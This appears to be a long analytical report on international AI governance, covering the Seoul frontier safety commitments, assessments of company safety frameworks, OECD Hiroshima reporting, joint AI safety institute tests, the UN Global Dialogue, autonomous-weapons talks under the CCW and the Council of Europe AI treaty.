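Governments' work on risk thresholds stalled after the Seoul summit in May 2024, but sixteen AI developers had also agreed there to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and publish them before the Paris summit. Two other international projects also set tasks whose completion outsiders can check. Under the G7's code of conduct, companies publish reports on how they manage risk, and government institutes from several countries have tested the same models together.

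### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered promises, which come down to five tasks:

- Assess the risks of frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training.
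- Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company chose them.
- Plan what to do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- Give people inside the company the responsibility and resources to do all this.
- Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, and explain what part outsiders such as governments play in checking it.

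The promise to publish is an operational commitment, because anyone can see whether a named company posted its document by the deadline. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

The text also lets companies change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", as long as they announce the changes and give their reasons. This was sensible in 2024, when nobody knew much about testing for these dangers. But it means a company can lower its standards and still keep its commitments if it explains why.

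Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions three days before the Paris summit opened. Two of China's best-known developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed.

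### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the documents, showed the following about a month after the deadline of 10 February 2025:

| Status in March 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
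| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies on whether they had done everything they promised. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The highest grade, Anthropic's, was only a B-, because even companies that had completed every task had written vague thresholds.

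In December 2025, METR still listed the same six companies without a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a November 2025 paper, counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken the promise, probably because it includes IBM and Samsung. The latest check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026. According to the index, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had still not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline. The index does not cover the other four companies.

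None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines, and he later signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. These are strong statements, but they require less of a company than a framework that outsiders can grade. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had not signed the commitments, but its framework shows that Chinese developers can write one.

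The commitments probably led some companies to publish frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Nine more companies published one within ten months of the summit. Some might have done so anyway, since the EU was then drafting a code of practice that asks for similar documents, but a public deadline gave them a reason to finish.

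### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework that leaves out much of what it promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. All of them describe safeguards for models in use and some form of accountability. All but three (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's) set thresholds based on what a model can do. Leaving these out doesn't necessarily break the Seoul promise, because its text allows companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk. Nine frameworks give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

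Like the Beijing red lines, the thresholds depend on judgements of degree. In the version of its policy that METR examined, Anthropic's first threshold for weapons of mass destruction is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training. OpenAI's equivalent for biological and chemical weapons is "meaningful" assistance to novices. Neither company gives a number, though OpenAI does give a point of comparison, the tools available in 2021.

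*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the same twelve frameworks in more detail, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it ignored, 25% on one it partly addressed, and 100% on one it fulfilled completely. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each part, others checked the results, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

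The median score among the twelve frameworks was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while Cohere came last with 8%. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Almost none described a way to discover unforeseen kinds of danger, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

These percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, which never required companies to match the nuclear industry. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and that score is a better guide to what companies could reasonably do. Stelling and colleagues all worked for SaferAI, a non-profit that also helped G42 write its framework, and they disclose this potential conflict of interest. G42 came third, which may reflect good advice.

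### Scores for what companies do

A framework doesn't show whether a company follows it, so other researchers have tried to score what companies do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses public disclosures to score 16 companies on an earlier set of eight promises, made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83.3%.

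Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security but prefer not to describe it, since the details could help attackers. A low score therefore shows only that outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept its promise.

The Future of Life Institute's index grades AI companies on both their documents and their conduct. For the July 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from test results to the treatment of whistleblowers, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic averaged 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta averaged 1.32 and the other five were below 1, with Mistral last.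 The industry was weakest at preparing for extreme risks from future systems, where no company did better than a D+.

The index involves more judgement than SaferAI's scoring. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each heading, and they could not verify what companies reported. The institute also campaigns on AI risk. It organised a call to prohibit superintelligence, and one of the index's headings is whether a company endorsed that call, so a company that thinks such a ban would be a mistake will lose marks.

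The method also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made firmer promises and described more explicitly how disasters might happen. The Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead, partly because of its research and testing. A buyer or minister who relied on one ranking could easily misjudge either company.

### From a summit promise to a release: Grok 4

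xAI's model Grok 4 shows what can happen to a promise between a summit and a product launch.

1. In May 2024 xAI signed the Seoul commitments, which included setting thresholds and planning what to do if a model reached one.
2. By the Paris deadline it had published a draft framework. The draft contained specific thresholds, including some for cyberattacks.
3. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests were above the draft's thresholds. It did so without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests, although its framework included a commitment to share results.
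4. In August 2025 it published the final framework, without those thresholds.

xAI could reply that a draft does not bind anyone. But it had promised a finished framework by February, so this would mean using one missed promise to excuse another. A better defence is that crossing a threshold did not oblige xAI to withhold the model if its safeguards were adequate. That may be true, but when Grok 4 came out there was no model card from which outsiders could judge. The Seoul text also lets companies revise their thresholds only if they explain why.

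A year later the problem remained. The experts who graded xAI for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

Companies sometimes hold a model back voluntarily, but a government can still overrule their judgment of when it is ready for release. Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities by itself, and the company judged it too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds.

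### The retreat from promises to pause

The strongest promise in the Seoul text is not to develop or deploy a model if nothing can bring its risk below the threshold. The text contains no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead with such models.

Several companies have since made such an exception or dropped the promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting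 replacement.

A serious argument for the exception is that if a careful developer stops, a competitor that takes fewer precautions may release the same dangerous system a few months later. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none will stop. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, because Anthropic's framework was the best regarded.

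In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development together, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Their support was conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others can verify. They did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Companies cannot easily arrange such a pause by themselves, so it would depend on governments, which have so far announced only a dialogue and an incident channel.

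### The Hiroshima code and the OECD reports

The G7's code of conduct of October 2023 lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. At first nobody collected evidence on whether these organisations followed it. The OECD then wrote a questionnaire, which 20 organisations from 10 countries tried out in the summer of 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD began accepting reports on 7 February 2025.

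The OECD uses its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* to ask organisations how they assess and manage risk, report incidents and share information. It publishes the answers in full and encourages companies to update them every year. Readers can therefore compare two companies' answers to the same question, which is difficult with safety frameworks because each company organises its own differently.

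Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names the 13 companies that first agreed to take part in the framework. Seven were Japanese, including Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank, and the rest were American. Japan had started the process during its G7 presidency, and its companies seem to have felt a duty to support it. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported under the framework by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not reported, although they are based in G7 countries. The three Chinese companies, whose government had no part in writing the code, had not reported either.

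Participation grew slowly, with at most a handful of organisations joining in the year after the first round. The OECD's first analysis, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, covered 20 organisations, although the OECD's website now lists 25 reports for that round. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American policy group CAIDP, also counts 25 organisations as of 4 May 2026.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire, aimed especially at small and medium-sized companies and covering businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). This will make the reports more representative of the economy, but a small firm that uses someone else's chatbot has little to report about catastrophic risk. A rise from 25 reports to 50 would therefore not show that twice as many frontier developers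 were reporting. The next analysis will use reports the OECD received by 1 September 2026.

Nobody verifies the answers that participants submit. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD lists participants under the Hiroshima name but does not endorse or certify them. If a company reports that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, outsiders can confirm that it made the statement and perhaps find a contradiction with something it published elsewhere, but they cannot check the tests themselves.

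OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann called incident reporting and coordinated transparency the most important safety infrastructure to build now, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Yet OpenAI, which had completed the OECD's questionnaire, told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. OpenAI noticed the break-in at Australia's health portal in August but did not tell Australia until September.

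Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also have a private arrangement, agreed in 2025, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had successfully shared such information, but it did not say which companies had shared what. The forum could publish the number of alerts and how long members took to respond without revealing any vulnerability.

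Outsiders also score the governments behind the code. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects promises from each summit and checks what each member did about them before the next one. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. The group averages these marks and converts the result to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. If five of the eight members, counting the EU, comply fully with a promise on AI, two comply partly and one does nothing, the average is 0.5 and the score is 75%. If all eight only make a start, the score is still 50%, which makes their progress sound greater than it is. Members also get credit for acting whether or not the action worked, and a modest promise is easier to score well on than an ambitious one.

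### The institutes' joint tests

Governments could check companies' claims by testing the models themselves, but they need access to do so. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's institute that access by late April 2024.

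In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the ten countries and the EU that signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul also promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The network of institutes began work in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya had not signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed but took part in the network only through the EU.

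The institutes ran their first joint test for that meeting. American, British and Singaporean experts led the test of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to make things up when it should rely only on a supplied text. The main lesson was that small differences in method, and in how each team hosted the model, changed the results.

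Differences in how laboratories run tests could cause diplomatic disputes. A treaty might, for example, require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a test of hacking skills. If one country's laboratory measured 55% and another's measured 65% for the same model, each government could accuse the other of bad faith when the gap was caused by a different server setting.

Singapore led the second exercise, which finished in time for the Paris summit. The testers tried two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether the models would help with violent and non-violent crimes, reveal private information or infringe copyright, and whether tricks designed to defeat their safeguards would work.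 Both people and another AI model judged the answers.

The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, so a model that passes in English may still fail a user in Nairobi or Hyderabad. The AI judge's reliability varied too, and the testers concluded that people need to check its verdicts. They also found that literal translation was not enough. A question about a local scam or law has to make sense where the language is spoken, or the model may refuse or answer it for the wrong reasons.

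The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led tests of whether they leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and Britain led tests of their hacking skills. The institutes focused more on how to run such tests than on how well the models did. An agent takes many steps and uses several tools, so testers have to make more choices, such as how many attempts to allow, and each choice can change the score.

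The participants have learned a lot about measurement, but these exercises put little pressure on companies. The first two used models whose weights were already public, so no developer had to grant access and no release depended on the outcome. The reports on the second and third exercises list participants from every founding member except the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

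China was not a founding member, and no Chinese institute took part in the three exercises. China's own safety network began work after the international one, and Beijing generally prefers to handle AI governance through the UN. But the two countries could compare methods on a public model without revealing any secrets. The exchange on testing that Bessent wants could begin with both sides testing a published model from each country to see whether they get the same results.

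### Whether such promises are worth having

Critics of voluntary commitments say that a promise to act on "severe" or "meaningful" risk is so vague that a company can hardly break it, and that the company can rewrite the promise if it becomes inconvenient. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

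Frequent revision can be justified, since a policy from 2023 would miss much of what models can do now. But Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders struggle to tell whether a revision strengthens or weakens a policy. The Seoul text requires such explanations, so companies could answer much of the criticism by giving the explanations they have already promised.

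Defenders reply that even a weak promise, once published, gives other people something to check and build on. Nobody could have pointed out that Grok 4 exceeded xAI's thresholds if xAI had never published any. Researchers noticed the retreat on pausing by comparing old and new versions of the same documents. Lawmakers have also built on the frameworks, most directly in California, where a large developer must now comply with the framework it publishes.

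That last step may make frameworks vaguer, because once a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to remove anything precise. A law can counter this by setting minimum contents, and the EU's code of practice does call for measurable risk tiers. The defenders will have a much stronger case if the next round of frameworks contains more numbers, and the critics will if it contains more phrases like "as appropriate".

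Independent checks would help in either case. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies pay an outside firm to check whether they follow their own rules, because outsiders often can't tell. Anthropic and G42 have committed to such reviews. A reviewer would still depend on the company for access and payment, as financial auditors do, and could only report on whether the company had followed its framework, even if the framework was weak. But a reviewer with access to internal records could have asked xAI before Grok 4's launch which thresholds applied to the model.

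## United Nations forums and the consensus rule

The network of AI safety institutes started with ten members and finished three joint tests in about eight months. The United Nations has 193 members and works much more slowly, but it can offer legitimacy, since governments are more willing to follow rules they helped to write. It also lets the 118 countries that the UN panel found missing from the main discussions of AI governance take part. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, says that frontier developers are concentrated in two countries and that developing countries fear falling too far behind to catch up.

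Universal membership makes negotiations slow. If each of 193 delegations speaks for five minutes, the speeches alone take 16 hours. The text also becomes less precise, because it has to suit governments that want opposite things.

A large forum can make decisions without giving every member a veto. The UN General Assembly adopts most of its texts without a vote, but any member can ask for one, and then a majority decides (two-thirds on important questions). A government that objects alone knows it would lose. Under the consensus rule, members cannot settle a disagreement by voting, so one government can block a decision that all the others support.

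### From an advisory body to resolution 79/325

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body of nearly 40 experts to work out what the UN should do about AI. In September 2024 they made seven proposals, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. They did not recommend an international agency with the power to inspect, though they thought governments might need one if the risks grew.

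Days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they promised to set up the panel and the dialogue. The Compact was an annex to a larger text, the Pact for the Future, which Russia tried to amend at the last minute. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, whereas under the consensus rule Russia could have held up the whole package. The Assembly then adopted the package without a vote.

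Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Diplomats did most of the bargaining in private, but comparing the resolution with the experts' proposals shows what was dropped.

| What the advisory body proposed | What governments had agreed to by August 2025 |
|---|---|
| An independent scientific panel | A 40-member panel that covers only non-military uses and may not prescribe policy |
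| A policy dialogue twice a year | One dialogue in 2026 and one in 2027 |
| A global fund for AI | A request for options for voluntary funding |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | A general office for digital and emerging technologies |

Governments wary of the UN kept military AI, policy recommendations and compulsory funding out of its remit. Developing countries did not get the fund, but they got their concerns onto the agenda. According to the United Nations page on the Dialogue, one of the Dialogue's four themes comes from the resolution's clauses on capacity-building, access to high-performance computing and open-source models. ITU noted that governments also attached the first Dialogue to an existing event, the AI for Good summit in Geneva.

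These concessions did not keep the United States' support. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members, but the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2.

### The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Tammsaar and his co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, held six months of consultations before the Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the roughly 1,500 written submissions, governments, unlike most other groups, ranked capacity-building above safety. This is most likely because few governments have a frontier developer to regulate, but many have hospitals and universities that lack computing power. The submissions were voluntary, so the ranking does not measure public opinion. The two priorities also overlap, because a country without skilled staff cannot test a model for safety.

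Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) puts the number of countries at more than 170.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She argued that companies often understand AI better than governments do and should be full partners in shaping standards, according to G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, had used stronger language in September 2025, when he told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, as the newsletter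 AI Safety in China reported. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that only the United States pushed back when the UN launched the Dialogue that month.

China took the opposite view. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be "the main channel" for governing AI and spoke about sharing the benefits widely, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The European Union also supported the Dialogue but focused on what governments should do there. Its representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

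The meeting did not produce a declaration. Instead, the co-chairs published their own summary in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
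- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes, but it is not one of the four areas of convergence. The summary mentions risks and harm to children, but the areas of convergence do not include testing, loss of control or incident reporting. The conclusions therefore largely leave out the top priority of most non-governmental groups.

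The summary is also weak as a commitment. The two ambassadors who served as co-chairs wrote it, no government had to accept it, and none could block it. They could therefore publish it despite the American position, but the convergence it describes is their impression and not yet a principle that states have declared.

Some people had hoped for much more. Tammsaar wanted the meeting to "spark AI's San Francisco moment", IT-Online reported, referring to the 1945 conference where governments founded the UN. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* had proposed six outcomes for the first two Dialogues, beginning with a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. The Geneva meeting produced none of them. Tanner and colleagues reported that, among experts who discussed the meeting later that month, several saw it as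 a good start and some as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance, but others found its discussions abstract.

### The second Dialogue

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, have a harder task than their predecessors. They must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

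Governments will therefore have to agree on wording, which the first co-chairs avoided asking them to do. Those co-chairs recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, which means governments disagree about nearly every part of it. The new co-chairs could again settle for four sentences that nobody disputes. A more useful text would commit governments to something small and specific, such as naming an office that receives reports of AI incidents. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after New York, so this text will also influence whether governments give it one.

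### How one government can block the talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without human intervention. Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs through separate protocols. The parties decided in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons. They held expert meetings in each of the next three years and then handed the work to a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

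Every decision in these talks requires consensus. The chair presents a text and asks for objections. If one delegation objects, the chair can look for vaguer wording, delete the passage or give up on the text. A delegation can also obstruct the talks by rejecting the agenda or the meeting dates, which require consensus too. In March 2022, two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the agenda for the experts' meeting, so the meeting had to continue informally.

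Deleting a disputed passage is often the easiest way to reach consensus. WILPF reported that Belgium warned in 2026 against a "consensus spree" of deletions. Campaigners quoted in Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* accuse a few states of abusing the consensus rule to weaken language that most other states support.

### What thirteen years of discussion settled

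In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 general principles, including that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2023 they asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, "without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025). This left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with a warning that nothing has reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus". This lets a delegation compromise on one paragraph without losing its leverage over the others, but a late objection can reopen the whole bargain. The experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026.

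A week later, In den Bosch summarised the result, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Governments had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and confirmed that the law of war applies to them. They had also agreed that people must exercise the control and judgement needed to comply with that law, and that someone remains accountable. The requirement closest to reliability is that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect from it.

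The description depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its makers designed it to do, in den Bosch explained in another United Nations transcript. For example, a drone that searches a valley for tanks and selects its own targets among them would count, but a missile that can only attack one formation its crew has already identified probably would not.

Several governments regretted what the text left out. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama wanted practical guidance on human control, and France wanted more work on legal reviews of modified weapons and on how far a system may change its own mission settings. These gaps matter for reliability because a weapon can pass its tests and then behave differently after a software update.

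A government can also join a consensus while limiting what its agreement means. Türkiye accepted the report but stated for the record that "must" in the text refers only to obligations a state already has. It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty, and that its acceptance did not make the rules customary law, which can bind states without a treaty.

Concern about customary law helps explain why a government would block a treaty it could refuse to join. If most of the world accepts a ban, other states may start to treat it as the standard for everyone.

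### The decision of 21 November 2026

In November the parties met to decide what to do with the agreed elements. Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had called for a treaty to be finished by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

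The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law was sufficient and raised procedural objections. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, says the attempt to agree on treaty negotiations failed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session.

The parties then agreed that the experts should spend 2027 and 2028 preparing an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The parties will decide whether the instrument is binding only after the experts have drafted it. They also have yet to settle which weapons to ban and which only to regulate.

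The mandate is stronger than the last one because the experts now have to write an instrument, not just elements of one. Switzerland called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's disappointment seems justified, because the United States and Russia can still object to any sentence in the draft and, in 2028, to making it binding.

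The convention's history is not much more encouraging. Its parties have not adopted new limits on the use of any weapon since 1996, although a 2003 protocol deals with unexploded munitions left after a war. They did ban blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them in battle. But few armies were counting on them, whereas countries are already developing and using autonomous weapons.

Governments frustrated by the consensus rule could negotiate elsewhere. When the CCW produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside it. They signed a treaty 14 months later, and more than 160 states eventually joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. On autonomous weapons, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold extra talks in New York.

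South Africa wants a treaty but warned against moving the talks out of the CCW, because the convention includes states with different military capabilities and security interests. A treaty without the main military powers could stigmatise autonomous weapons, as the landmine ban stigmatised mines, but it would not directly limit the armies that have most of the autonomous weapons.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

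China calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, but it is also creating its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi has said its purpose is cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. A Chinese vice foreign minister told the UN in September 2025 that the organisation could complement the new panel and Dialogue.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026 at a conference in Shanghai, where the headquarters is planned. The conference chair's statement backed the agreement and called for stronger safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reported that the presidents or prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended.

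By early December 2026, no one had publicly announced that the agreement was in force, so the organisation was still only a signed plan. Experts at the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. They thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China has so far helped other countries more by releasing free models than through diplomacy.

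The organisation promises to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, so its low African membership is a problem, though this criticism may be too harsh when the organisation barely exists. It would become more relevant to safety if its members agreed on how to test the Chinese models that many of them use.

The United States' supply-chain programme, Pax Silica, is a rival group that had 24 signatories by late June 2026. Some of the experts feared that the two groups would divide the world into blocs. But Kazakhstan has avoided choosing between them, and its president went to Shanghai about three weeks after the country joined Pax Silica.

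### Whether every country needs to be in the room

The case for small groups is that a few governments with technical staff can work quickly and in detail. The safety institutes learned how server settings change test results, which 163 delegations could hardly have done in two days. But size explains only part of the difference, because the institutes also largely agreed on what they wanted, and their tests put little pressure on anyone. If the United States, Russia and Austria had met alone to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, they would probably have reached the same deadlock.

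Small groups can also lose interest. The G7 updated its reporting framework for AI companies in May 2026, but its leaders' texts a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process.

The case for including every country in a forum depends on the problem. Two laboratories are enough to compare methods of testing a model. A system for reporting cyberattacks by AI agents needs far more countries, because an attack can start or do damage almost anywhere. Limits on frontier AI development would need the United States and China above all, and 150 other governments would not make up for the absence of either.

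One expert at the July discussion thought the UN could do most by coordinating existing groups without creating new frameworks. This seems sensible, since small groups could develop technical methods and the UN could help other countries adapt them. But poorer countries might then receive finished rules and have little chance to change them.

Small groups can miss problems that their members rarely encounter. The safety institutes' ten test languages did not include Tigrinya. The UN panel, which has a wider membership, drew attention to dangerous mistranslations into that language.

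## What has become binding, and how long it took

By early December 2026, the UN's forums had not produced a binding rule on AI. Non-binding agreements can also become law outside those forums. Governments can write a treaty, which takes effect once enough of them ratify (formally accept) it, or a legislature can put what others have agreed on into domestic law. The main treaty on AI has taken about seven years so far and is still not in force. Domestic law has sometimes moved faster. California's law on frontier AI took effect less than 20 months after companies made similar promises in Seoul.

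### How the Council of Europe wrote a treaty

In 2019 the Council of Europe asked a committee called CAHAI to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible, according to Cybil Portal's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council's parliamentary assembly supported this work and called for a binding text that would apply to everyone involved with AI. CAHAI finished a list of possible elements in December 2021. A second committee took over in 2022 and negotiated the treaty, which ministers adopted in May 2024. Countries began signing it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

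Eleven states outside the organisation, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, joined the negotiations. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers.

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), the treaty's negotiators took into account the OECD's principles, UNESCO's recommendation and the G7's Hiroshima code, among other texts, and drew inspiration from the Bletchley Declaration. This is good evidence that non-binding texts can influence a treaty, although the list doesn't show how much each one mattered. The drafters took the definition of an AI system from the OECD, which is the clearest case of copying.

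### What the treaty requires

The text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), sets general duties that later agreements can fill in. Each party must:

- keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, and protect courts, elections and public debate from it;
- give people enough information to challenge important decisions that involve AI, and a way to complain;
- assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, which "where appropriate" includes requiring tests before first use;
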